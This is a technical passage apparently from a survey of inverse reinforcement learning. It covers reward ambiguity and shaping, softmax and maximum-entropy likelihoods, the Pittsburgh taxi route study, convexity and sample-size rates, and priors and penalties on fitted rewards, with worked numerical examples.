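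Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. One version maximises the total, over all states, of the gap in Q between the expert's action and the next best one. The analyst has to limit the size of the rewards, because doubling them would double every gap. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the rule gives R(A) = 1 and R(B) = −1. The rule excludes the constant reward, but the difference of 2 comes from the analyst's limit and would be the same for any expert who behaved this way.

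Sometimes only constant rewards make the observed behavior optimal. The phone's owner leaves a charged phone alone and plugs in a low one. If the reward depended only on the phone's condition, leaving a charged phone alone would be optimal only if a low phone were worth at least as much as a charged one, and plugging in a low phone would be optimal only if a charged phone were worth at least as much as a low one. Both can be true only if the two conditions have the same reward.

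### The shaping theorem

In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had studied a related question for people who design rewards: what can a designer add to a reward without ever changing the best policy? Their answer was any term of the form f(s) − γf(s′), where s′ is the state that actually comes next. Along any path, the discounted total of these terms is

[f(s₀) − γf(s₁)] + γ[f(s₁) − γf(s₂)] + … = f(s₀).

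Every policy therefore gains the same amount from a given starting state, so their ranking stays the same. They also proved that for any other kind of addition, there is some environment and reward for which the best policy changes.

The shaping term resembles f − γPf in the formula for compatible rewards, but the theorem holds for all environments, while the set of compatible rewards is specific to one policy in one environment. Pf averages f(s′) using that environment's transition probabilities, which gives a fixed number for each state and action that is wrong once the probabilities change.

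For example, the analyst in the previous section who wrongly gave "leave" a reward of zero in both states recovered the true rewards plus a shaping term with f(charged) = 1.33 and f(low) = 4. For leaving a charged phone, the term is 0.67 if the phone is still charged the next evening and −0.67 if it is low. These outcomes are equally likely with the old battery, so the term averages zero, but with the new battery it averages 0.53. An analyst who stored the term as a function of the next state would get the new average automatically and correctly predict that the owner plugs in a charged phone 28% of the time, while one who stored only the old average would predict 39%.

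Shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity in the reward when the expert follows a softmax policy in a known environment, but only some of it when the expert always takes the best action, because many other changes to the reward also leave the best action unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the softmax result from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones. It also shows that shaping terms are exactly the rewards under which no action ever has an advantage over another, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.

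### Experts who make mistakes

Real demonstrations contain mistakes, and margin methods cope badly when no reward makes the recorded behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. In 2007 two pairs of researchers, Deepak Ramachandran with Eyal Amir and Gergely Neu with Csaba Szepesvári, instead used an expert who chooses actions with probability

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q\*(s,a)/λ),

where Q\* comes from the ordinary Bellman equation. Ramachandran and Amir combined this likelihood with a prior over rewards. Neu and Szepesvári minimised the squared difference between the policy and the observed choice frequencies.

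This expert makes mistakes now but plans as if it will make none later. The soft Bellman equation calculates future value on the assumption that later choices also follow the softmax. The two models give similar probabilities in the phone example. The owner leaves a charged phone alone 69% of the time under the 2007 model and 68% under the soft Bellman equation, and plugs in a low one 80% of the time under the 2007 model and 81% under the soft Bellman equation. In 2011, Monica Babes and colleagues used the name maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning for a related method, which they combined with clustering to handle demonstrations from experts with different goals.

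In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that models built on Q\* can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places. One branches off at the start, and the other two share a road before they split. A driver who follows the 2007 model takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. In some environments, the best policy is not the most probable one under these models.

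Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole paths:

P(path) = exp(θ·f_path) / Z.

f_path is the vector of feature counts along the path, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, θ is the vector of their reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Among all distributions over paths with the same average feature counts as the expert's, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences beyond those the counts imply. Each of the three routes now has probability one third.

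The soft Bellman equation gives the same answer when λ = 1. A later choice between two routes adds log 2 to the value of the shared road, so the driver takes it two thirds of the time. But equal shares are not sensible if the two routes on the shared road differ only in which side of a small square they pass, because most drivers would see two options rather than three. Economists have long known this weakness of softmax choice as the red bus–blue bus problem.

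### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the path model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible transitions between them. The researchers divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest for training and the remaining 7,403 for testing.

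The reward had only 22 features, describing road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers weigh these the same way wherever they are going, so they used one set of weights for every destination. Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and end.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the real route |
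|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax over Q\*, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over Q\*, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path model did best on all three measures, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant. In shared distance, it beat the 2007 model by only one to one and a half percentage points. The difference in log-probability looks larger, since the path model gives the typical real route almost three times the probability that the 2007 model does. However, Ziebart and colleagues trained the path model on a restricted class of reasonably good routes. If they also used that class to compute the test probabilities, the probability was divided among fewer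 routes, which would have raised the path model's score.

Because the model gives probabilities, they could also use Bayes' theorem to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. A method that returns only the best route offers no direct way to do this.

### The gradient of the likelihood

To fit a reward by maximum likelihood, an analyst usually starts with trial parameters and repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. This direction is the gradient. Write ∂ for the derivative with respect to one parameter of the reward. Since log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ for the softmax policy,

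∂ log π(a|s) = [∂Q(s,a) − ∂V(s)] / λ.

Differentiating V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) gives a weighted average in which the weights are the choice probabilities:

∂V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) ∂Q(s,a).

The soft Bellman equation gives

∂Q(s,a) = ∂R(s,a) + γP∂V(s,a).

The last two equations have the same form as the equations for a policy's value, with ∂R in place of the reward. So ∂Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of ∂R if the expert takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Because π is fixed, computing ∂Q only requires solving linear equations.

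If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the derivative of R with respect to a feature's weight is the feature itself, so ∂Q is that feature's expected discounted count. Up to the factor 1/λ, each recorded decision then contributes to the log-likelihood gradient the count expected after the chosen action minus the average count expected in that state.

In the phone example, the feature is 1 on days when the owner leaves a low phone unplugged and 0 otherwise. Its weight is the reward for the phone dying, currently −2, and the other rewards are known. On an evening when the phone is low, the expected discounted number of such days is 1.116 if the owner leaves it unplugged and 0.030 if the owner plugs it in. The average, weighted by the model's probabilities of 19% and 81%, is 0.233. Each observed "leave" therefore adds 1.116 − 0.233 = 0.883 to the gradient, and each "plug in" adds 0.030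 − 0.233 = −0.203. If the owner plugged in the phone on eight of ten low evenings, the gradient is about 0.14. It is positive because the owner left the phone unplugged on 20% of those evenings, slightly more than the 19% the model predicts. The likelihood is highest at a weight of about −1.92.

### When the gradient compares feature counts

Many accounts of inverse reinforcement learning give a simpler gradient: the expert's feature counts minus the model's. To see when this is correct, give the decision at time t a weight of γᵗ and add up the contributions along one trajectory. With φ for the feature, the total multiplied by λ is

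Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ,aₜ) − ∂V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹[P∂V(sₜ,aₜ) − ∂V(sₜ₊₁)].

The first sum is the expert's discounted feature count, and ∂V(s₀) is the count expected under the model from the same starting state. The last sum comes from randomness in the transitions, because it compares the average over possible next states with the state that actually followed. It is zero if transitions are deterministic, and it averages to zero over unlimited data. With random transitions and a finite record, the simple formula is approximate.

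The formula also depends on the weights γᵗ. The ordinary likelihood weights all decisions equally, so the terms cancel in this way only when γ = 1. Gleave and Toyer therefore define a discounted likelihood, which raises the probability of each action to the power γᵗ, and note that the result is not a proper probability distribution. For tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the ordinary likelihood gives the simple formula.

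Where the formula holds, the expert's and the model's expected feature counts are equal at an interior maximum. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) had already based a method on linear rewards. If the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, two policies with equal expected counts earn the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. The fitted policy therefore earns the same expected true reward as the expert's policy, even if the fitted weights are wrong.

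### Why the 2008 model seeks risk

Roads lead where the map shows, so the taxi study did not have to deal with random transitions. For environments that have them, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the probability of each path by its transition probabilities:

P(path) ∝ exp(θ·f_path) × Π P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ).

They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer explain that in other cases, a path with a high enough reward can be very probable under the formula even if the expert has little chance of completing it, as if the expert could choose the outcome subject to a penalty for its improbability.

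Suppose an expert can choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 4 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth −3 on average, so with λ = 1 the softmax policy takes it with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. The 2008 formula averages the exponentials of the rewards instead of taking the exponential of the average. This gives the certain reward a weight of e¹ = 2.7 and the gamble a weight of ½e⁴ + ½e⁻¹⁰ = 27.3, almost none of which comes from the possible loss. The gamble therefore has a probability of 91%.

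The error carries over to the recovered reward. If the other rewards are known, fitting the 2008 formula to an expert who gambles 1.8% of the time gives a reward for winning of about −2.3 instead of 4, so an analyst would conclude that the expert dislikes winning.

Ziebart, J. Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey fixed this in 2010 by maximising a different entropy. The entropy of whole paths includes the randomness of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. The 2010 method uses causal entropy, which adds up only the randomness of each action given what the expert knows at that point. It finds the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature counts. In Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the Lagrange multipliers for the feature counts are the reward weights, and the solution is the softmax policy from the soft Bellman equation. Rust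 had derived the same choice formula from random shocks in 1987.

If transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the 2008 and 2010 models give the same path probabilities. The derivation from entropy requires a reward that is linear in the features. The likelihood is defined for any reward, and Gleave and Toyer say that non-linear rewards seem to work well in practice, but the argument from matching feature counts no longer justifies them.

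### A comparison with other criteria

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether likelihood is a better criterion than the alternatives. They used the softmax over Q\* and compared maximum likelihood with Neu and Szepesvári's squared-error policy matching and the feature-matching algorithm MWAL.

On two grid worlds with a designed structure, all three methods did well when the researchers computed derivatives in full. In one, where the agent had to follow a narrow passage past a pit, the likelihood method collected a reward of 0.987, compared with the expert's 0.996. Its results varied less between runs because it got stuck in poor solutions less often.

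The methods differed more clearly on a sailing task, in which the agent steers a boat to a goal while the wind changes at random. The reward has six features. Each method learned from 5,120 expert trajectories, and Ratia and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs. They also tried two approximations to the derivative of Q\* that need less computation. One ignores how the best policy changes with the reward, and the other accounts for only one step ahead. The table shows the true reward each learned policy collected, with the share of states where its best action matched the expert's in brackets. The expert collected −11.76.

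| Method | Full derivative | Policy held fixed | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 (93.9%) | −11.76 (93.9%) | −11.76 (94.5%) |
| Policy matching | −1,630 (90.9%) | −2,035 (91.1%) | −416 (93.9%) |
| MWAL | −15,440 (83.9%) | −395 (85.4%) | −16,814 (86.3%) |

The losses are enormous because the true reward gives sailing into the wind a weight of −100,000, so a few such moves dominate the score. With the one-step approximation, policy matching agreed with the expert in 93.9% of states, as often as maximum likelihood did with the policy held fixed, but it collected far less reward because its mistakes were in states where they incurred large penalties.

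The approximations also cut the likelihood method's running time from 332 seconds with the full derivative to 53 with the policy held fixed and 35 with the one-step version, with no loss of reward. These results support maximum likelihood for imitation on a small set of problems. They do not show that it recovers rewards better, because both measures assess the learned policy and the fitted weights were not compared with the true ones.

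### How well the attractions hold up

Under the softmax likelihood, no single action can rule out a reward function, but the model assumes that mistakes become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward. An action worth 10λ less than the best one adds about −10 to the log-likelihood. In the phone example, plugging in a low phone adds only −0.21, so one mistake of that size weighs as much as 48 evenings of sensible behaviour. A single serious slip by the demonstrator can therefore shift the estimate a good deal.

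The objective is also differentiable if the reward is. This is an advantage over assuming a perfect expert, whose best action either stays the same or switches abruptly when the reward changes slightly. The 2007 model keeps some of this difficulty because Q\* has kinks where two actions tie for best, which the soft Bellman equation smooths out. Even a smooth objective can have several peaks, so following the gradient may not lead to the highest one.

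Standard errors come from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum. In the phone example, ten low evenings give an estimate of −1.92 for the reward of the phone dying, with a standard error of about 0.7, so a rough 95% interval runs from −3.3 to −0.5. A thousand evenings with the same frequencies would reduce the standard error to about 0.07. This precision depends on knowing the other three rewards. If all four must be estimated, the log-likelihood is flat in two directions, and more data cannot determine the rewards.

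Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that for linear rewards, these flat directions are the same at all weights. They also show that these are exactly the directions that change the reward by a shaping term, apart from changes that can't be detected from the expert's paths. An analyst who knows the transition probabilities can therefore check for ambiguity before collecting data by computing the curvature at any trial weights. If the softmax model is wrong, the usual formula for standard errors is unreliable. A corrected formula exists, but it measures uncertainty about the best-fitting weights, which may differ from the expert's true weights.

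Maximizing the likelihood is a principled way to fit the policy because, with unlimited data, it yields the available policy closest to the expert's in Kullback-Leibler divergence. But this divergence does not depend on how much true reward a mistake loses, so a policy can be close to the expert's and still occasionally make a serious mistake, such as sailing into the wind.

### Convexity and the amount of data

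A loss function is convex if its value midway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Any local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so a suitable descent method can find the best fit. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that their likelihood problem is convex for deterministic transitions, and added in a footnote that random transitions make it non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain the difference by comparing the likelihood with the min-max objective behind the 2010 method.

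The min-max method looks for the reward under which the expert's record falls least short of the best achievable. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, its loss is

L(R) = J(R) − (average total reward in the record),

where J(R) is the highest expected total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy can achieve. For each fixed policy that total is a linear function of R plus a constant, and a maximum of such functions is convex. The average reward in the record is linear in R, so L is convex too.

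For a single trajectory from a fixed starting state, the two losses are related by

−λ Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = L(R) + Σₜ [V(sₜ₊₁) − PV(sₜ,aₜ)].

The last sum again measures luck in the transitions. It is zero when transitions are deterministic and averages to zero with unlimited data, so the two methods then give the same rewards. With finite data and random transitions, it can make the problem non-convex.

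Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example with states x and y and actions a and b. The expert starts in x. Action a leads to y, while b leads to x or y with equal probability. Rewards come only at the second step, where a earns θx in state x and θy in state y, and b earns nothing. The record contains a single trajectory, in which the expert took b, landed in y and then took a. The table compares two rewards and their midpoint for λ = 1.

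| θx, θy | Negative log-likelihood | Min-max loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 1.292 | 0.346 |
| −1, 3 (halfway) | 1.643 | 0.275 |
| −4, 2 | 1.480 | 0.426 |

The reward halfway between the other two has a lower likelihood than either of them, so the negative log-likelihood is not convex. The min-max loss is lower at the halfway point, which is consistent with convexity.

This problem matters mainly when the analyst restricts the reward. If every state and action has its own free reward, the formula for compatible rewards gives a smooth one-to-one correspondence between rewards and pairs of a policy and f. A local maximum of the likelihood over rewards is then also a local maximum over policies, and when policies are unrestricted, every local maximum is global. If the reward depends on only a few features and transitions are random, the likelihood can have local maxima that are not global.

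For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the squared error in the min-max estimate's weights falls as 1/n once the number of trajectories n is large enough. The excess loss, which is the extra Kullback-Leibler divergence from the expert compared with the best reward in the class, also falls as 1/n, while earlier guarantees gave only 1/√n. The new guarantees hold even if no reward in the class reproduces the expert exactly, and they do not require the expert to visit every state.

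The squared error falls as 1/n, so the error itself falls as 1/√n, the usual rate in statistics, and halving it takes four times as many trajectories. The measure also barely counts errors in directions that have little effect on behaviour, so a feature that seldom matters to the expert's choices can have a badly wrong weight even when the overall error is small.

With deterministic transitions and a correct model, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Maximum likelihood also achieves this rate, because it is then equivalent to the min-max method. With random transitions, the min-max method remains convex but can lose precision, because it matches feature counts that partly reflect chance transitions in the expert's data. The likelihood instead uses the probability of each action given the state the expert was actually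 in. In large samples with a correct model, the likelihood estimate is therefore at least as precise, if the analyst can find the maximum. Whether any method can combine this precision with efficient computation remains open.

Behavioural cloning can achieve the same 1/n rate when the expert's policy has a simple form. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, computation aside, fitting a reward is preferable when the reward is simple and the policy is hard to describe directly. For the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, for example, a cloned policy would need different turning probabilities at each junction for every destination, while the reward model used the same 22 features throughout the city.

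## Penalties and priors on the reward, 2007 to 2025

All compatible rewards have the same likelihood, so an analyst needs another criterion to choose one. In the penalised objective, the term Ω(R) is that criterion. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes much of the earlier work in the field as heuristics for preferring some rewards over others. With a penalty, the analyst has to write such a preference as an explicit formula.

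### Keeping the estimate finite

A penalty is also useful when the expert never takes some action. Suppose the phone's owner finds the phone low on ten evenings and plugs it in every time. Even if the other three rewards are known, no finite reward for a dying phone maximizes the likelihood, because lowering that reward always moves the predicted chance of plugging in closer to 100%.

If the analyst subtracts r²/(2σ²) from the total log-likelihood, where r is the reward for a dying phone and σ is a number the analyst chooses, the best estimate of r is finite. It is −3.0 if σ = 2 and −5.6 if σ = 10. Ten evenings of plugging in are evidence that the owner dislikes a dying phone, but they put no limit on how much, so the choice of σ largely determines the estimate. In large problems, some choices nearly always go unrecorded, because there are many more combinations of state and action than observations.

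### A log-prior is a penalty

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir treated the preference among rewards as a prior, a probability distribution P(R) that describes the analyst's beliefs before seeing any choices. Bayes' theorem combines it with the likelihood:

P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) × P(R).

The left side is called the posterior. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the reward with the highest posterior probability, which is known as maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of observations N turns this into the penalised objective, with

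Ω(R) = −(1/N) log P(R).

The penalty therefore has less weight in a longer record. Ramachandran and Amir list several priors for different kinds of problem. The table gives the penalty for each, without the factor 1/N or constants.

| Prior | Penalty | Rewards it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | none within the allowed range | no preference |
| Gaussian | Σ R²/(2σ²) | small rewards |
| Laplace | Σ \|R\|/b | mostly negligible rewards, with a few large ones |
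| Beta | ½ Σ [log(R/R_max) + log(1 − R/R_max)] | rewards near either end of the range, as when a few states are goals |
| Ising | J Σ R(s)R(s′) + H Σ R(s) | similar rewards in neighbouring states, if J is negative |

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2007) tested the Ising prior, which favours similar rewards in neighbouring states, on simulated adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, and most such details make little difference to the reward. The Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly better than a uniform or Gaussian prior.

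Choi and Kim show that several older methods amount to MAP estimation. For instance, maximum-margin planning corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and the 2008 path model of Ziebart and colleagues corresponds to a uniform prior.

Ramachandran and Amir prefer to summarise the posterior by its mean, because the posterior often has several peaks and the highest may not be representative. Choi and Kim object that the mean averages over many rewards that do not fit the behaviour. In their example with five states in a row, the mean reward leads to the wrong action in one state, even though the prior is centred on the true reward. The MAP reward leads to the right action in every state.

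In their simulated car race, the MAP reward also led to better driving than the mean. The expert reached the goal in 20 steps on average, compared with 25 for a driver using the MAP reward and 33 for one using the mean. But both estimates put too much weight on high speed: 0.29 for the MAP estimate and 0.32 for the mean, compared with a true weight of 0.10.

### Squared penalties

The simplest penalty is the sum of squared rewards, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. In the two-state example, the only free numbers are f(A) and f(B). If the record is unlimited and the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the method picks the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squares. Setting the derivatives with respect to f(A) and f(B) to zero gives

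0.5 R(A, stay) + R(A, move) − 0.5 R(B, move) = 0,

−0.5 R(A, move) + 0.5 R(B, stay) + R(B, move) = 0.

Substituting the formula for compatible rewards and solving gives f(A) = 1.84 and f(B) = 1.38. The rewards in A are 0.70 for staying and −0.46 for moving, and those in B are 0.00 and −0.23. If both actions in A now lead to B, the log-odds of staying are 0.70 + 0.46 = 1.16, so the analyst predicts that the expert will choose "stay" 76% of the time.

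This answer is unique because the sum of squares is strictly convex. But the choices don't support 76% any better than the 35% or 86.5% that other compatible rewards predicted earlier. The full posterior shows this uncertainty, which is lost if an analyst reports only the MAP reward. If each of the four rewards has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1, a 95% interval for the prediction runs from 57% to 88% even with unlimited data. At that point the policy is known exactly, so all the remaining uncertainty comes from the prior.

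Choi and Kim tested how much the prior matters on a 24 × 24 grid divided into 36 regions, each with its own reward weight. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution with variance 0.1 and gave each method ten trajectories of 50 steps. With the softmax likelihood, the distance between the estimated and true weights was 4.45 under a uniform prior and 0.83 under the correct Gaussian prior. Setting every weight to zero would typically give a distance of about 1.9, so the estimate under the uniform prior was less accurate than that guess. The two policies still performed similarly, falling short of the expert's value by 0.13 with the uniform prior and 0.16 with the Gaussian prior.

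### Absolute values and sparse rewards

Penalising the sum of the absolute values of the rewards or feature weights, as a Laplace prior does, tends to make many of them exactly zero. This is useful when an analyst has many candidate features and expects only a few to matter. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013) used the penalty to select features for robotic manipulation.

In the two-state example it doesn't even give a unique answer. When we substitute the formula for compatible rewards into the combination

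R(A, stay) − R(A, move) + R(B, stay) − R(B, move),

f(A) and f(B) cancel, leaving log 4 ≈ 1.39. The sum of absolute values can never be smaller than this combination. The two are equal whenever the rewards for staying are zero or positive and the rewards for moving are zero or negative, and many compatible rewards satisfy that condition. Three of them have only two non-zero entries, and any weighted average of the three is equally good.

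| Rule | R(A, stay) | R(A, move) | R(B, stay) | R(B, move) | Predicted chance of staying in A after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.70 | −0.46 | 0.00 | −0.23 | 76% |
| Smallest sum of absolute values, first solution | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Second solution | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | −0.46 | 72% |
| Third solution | 1.08 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 75% |

The three sparse solutions describe different experts. The first cares only about what happens in A, the second likes staying in A and dislikes leaving B, and the third likes staying put in either state. Minimizing the number of non-zero entries directly leaves even more ties, because six compatible rewards have two such entries and none has fewer. The predictions of these six rewards range from 50% to 86.5%.

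### The answer depends on the units

How an analyst codes the problem affects which reward a penalty selects, because the penalty treats all the numbers it applies to as comparable. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of four features, one for each combination of state and action, and the squared penalty applies to the weights. If the analyst codes the two features for staying as 0.1 instead of 1, their weights must be ten times as large to produce the same rewards, which makes the penalty on them 100 times as large. The prediction then rises from 76% to 86%, close to the 86.5% obtained by assuming that staying has zero reward. Shrinking the features for moving instead brings the prediction close to the 75% obtained by assuming that moving has zero reward.

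The prediction also depends on how the analyst divides up the states. Splitting B into two identical states makes the penalty count B's rewards twice, which raises the prediction from 76.1% to 76.8%. The expert and the environment are the same in all these cases. A later section describes an alternative penalty that weights each squared reward by how often the expert visits that state and takes that action, so splitting a state has no effect.

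### Smooth rewards

A different kind of prior holds that similar situations have similar rewards. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, describe each state by a list of features x and measure the similarity of states i and j by

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = β exp(−½ Σₘ Λₘ (xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ)²).

Here β sets the overall size of the rewards, and Λₘ sets how much a difference in feature m counts. Let u be the list of rewards and K the table of similarities between states. The penalty, apart from constants and a prior on β and Λ, is

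½ uᵀK⁻¹u + ½ log |K|.

The first term is large when similar states have different rewards. For two states with variance 1 and a similarity of 0.9, it is 0.53 if both rewards are 1, but 10 if one is 1 and the other is −1. An ordinary squared penalty would be the same in both cases.

The method also learns β and Λ from the demonstrations, so the demonstrations can determine which features matter. But as Λ or β goes to zero, log |K| goes to minus infinity, and the objective can grow without limit if the rewards also shrink to zero. Levine and colleagues prevent this with a further penalty on K, and they add another that favours using few features.

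They tested the method on a 32 × 32 grid with randomly placed coloured objects. The reward was positive near objects of both a first and a second colour, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. With at least 16 example paths of eight steps each, the learned rewards produced behaviour as good as the true reward did, including on new grids with the objects rearranged. In a driving simulator, where the task was to drive fast except near police vehicles, the method did only slightly better than the other methods on the original road when the features were discrete. Its advantage was large on new roads, which suggests that the other methods had imitated the driving without finding the features that explained it.

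Levine and colleagues note that they chose tasks that are hard for methods with linear rewards. They expect the older maximum-entropy method to do about as well where good linear features are already known. They also tested a linear method with a Laplace prior, which did better than the same method without the prior but could not represent the true reward.

### Penalties for neural-network rewards

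When the reward is a neural network, the size of the parameters is a poor guide to the shape of the function. As Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, point out, different parameters can have drastically different effects on the output, so penalising their squares or absolute values is often not enough. Finn and colleagues taught robots from demonstrations using networks with up to 16,000 parameters, and they penalised the output instead. They work with a cost c, the negative of a reward, and write cₜ for its value at step t of a trajectory. Their first penalty is

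Σₜ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²,

which is zero when the cost changes at a constant rate. The second applies only to demonstrations and is meant to make the cost fall as the robot approaches its goal:

Σₜ [max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]².

As printed, this second formula penalises only rises of more than 1 in a single step, so it tolerates small ones.

In simulated reaching and peg-insertion tasks, the first penalty improved performance significantly in all four settings, and the second improved it in three. Without the first, the simulated arm failed to get the peg into the hole. These results concern task performance and give little reason to think that the demonstrator's real cost changes smoothly. Someone who cares only about inserting the peg has a cost that drops suddenly at the end, which the first penalty discourages. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that sharp changes are sometimes preferable.

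Finn and colleagues' tests on a real robot show the difference between imitating a task and recovering a reusable cost. When the robot had to pour almonds into a cup in a new position, it succeeded 84.7% of the time if it continued learning the cost while it practised, but 34% of the time if it trained a new policy on a cost it had already learned. On an easier task, placing a plate in a rack, both approaches succeeded every time. An attempt to learn a cost directly from image pixels failed because the problem was too underdetermined, and they suggest that it would need a penalty designed for images.

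### Few changes and few features

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply priors to rewards that change over time. For example, an animal may explore, then look for water when it gets thirsty, then go home. The task lasts T steps, and with λ = 1 the compatible rewards are

Rₜ(s,a) = log πₜ(a|s) + fₜ(s) − γPfₜ₊₁(s,a), with f_T = 0.

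When the reward can change over time, the ambiguity includes a free function for every time step, so it is much greater than with a fixed reward. Shehab and colleagues still require the reward to fit the policy exactly, and they look for the simplest reward that does, using one of two definitions of "simplest".

In the first, the simplest reward is the one that changes at the fewest time steps. The algorithm works backwards from the last time step, extending each period of constant reward as far as the policy allows before starting a new one. It provably finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

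Under the second prior, the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few unknown features. If the rewards at successive times form the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so the method instead minimises a convex substitute, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

Neither method is guaranteed to find the true reward. The first can find it only if the true reward has fewer changes than any other compatible reward. Even then, adding a constant to every reward does not affect behaviour in a task of fixed length. For the second, the true reward must also be the one that minimises the nuclear norm, and Shehab and colleagues do not prove when this happens. Both methods assume known transition probabilities and need an accurate estimate of the policy at every time step.

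Meeting that last requirement takes a lot of data. On a 5 × 5 grid with 50 time steps and five true changes, the first method found all the change times when it was given the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. To allow for sampling error, the method accepts any reward that fits the estimated policy within a margin, and a wide margin allows simpler rewards.

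The second method transferred well in a test where the true reward had two features and the method was given the exact policy. Shehab and colleagues learned rewards on an open grid, then used them to predict behaviour on grids with barriers or with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. The table shows the average log-likelihood of behaviour under the true reward, where higher is better.

| Prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
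|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Fewest features | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Maximum entropy with a fixed reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

Even with the true features, the fixed-reward method made worse predictions on both grids than assuming that behaviour would stay the same. A reward based on a wrong assumption can therefore be less useful for transfer than no reward.

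### How the weight distorts the policy

So far the penalty has only broken ties between rewards that fit equally well. If its weight doesn't shrink to zero, it also affects the fit. At the best estimate, the gradient of the penalty, which favors simpler rewards, must balance the gradient of the likelihood. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward, the likelihood's gradient is zero once the fitted policy equals the expert's. An exact fit is therefore possible only if the penalty's gradient is also zero there.

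In the two-state example, suppose the analyst has an unlimited record and subtracts 0.1 times the sum of squared rewards from the average log-likelihood. This penalty lowers the fitted expert's chance of staying in A from 80% to 71%, and in B from 50% to 48%. The prediction for the changed environment falls from 76% to 68%. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 implies a weight of 0.1 for five observations. For 500 observations it implies a weight of 0.001, at which the fitted chance of staying in A would be 79.9%.

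*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) gives a general description of this distortion for the min-max objective from the previous section. Let ρ_π(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy π visits state s and takes action a, and let ρ_E be the same quantity for the expert. Without a penalty, the fitted policy has exactly the expert's visits. With a convex penalty ψ on the cost, the fitted policy solves a problem that *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes as

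minimise over π: ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π),

where H(π) is the policy's total entropy and ψ\* is a function derived from ψ, called its convex conjugate. If ψ is w times the sum of squares, then ψ\* is the sum of squared differences in visits divided by 4w. A larger w makes mismatches cheaper, so the policy can be more random. The fitted reward is

R(s,a) = [ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)] / (2w).

The reward is therefore positive where the expert goes more often than the fitted policy does, and it would be zero everywhere if the two matched exactly.

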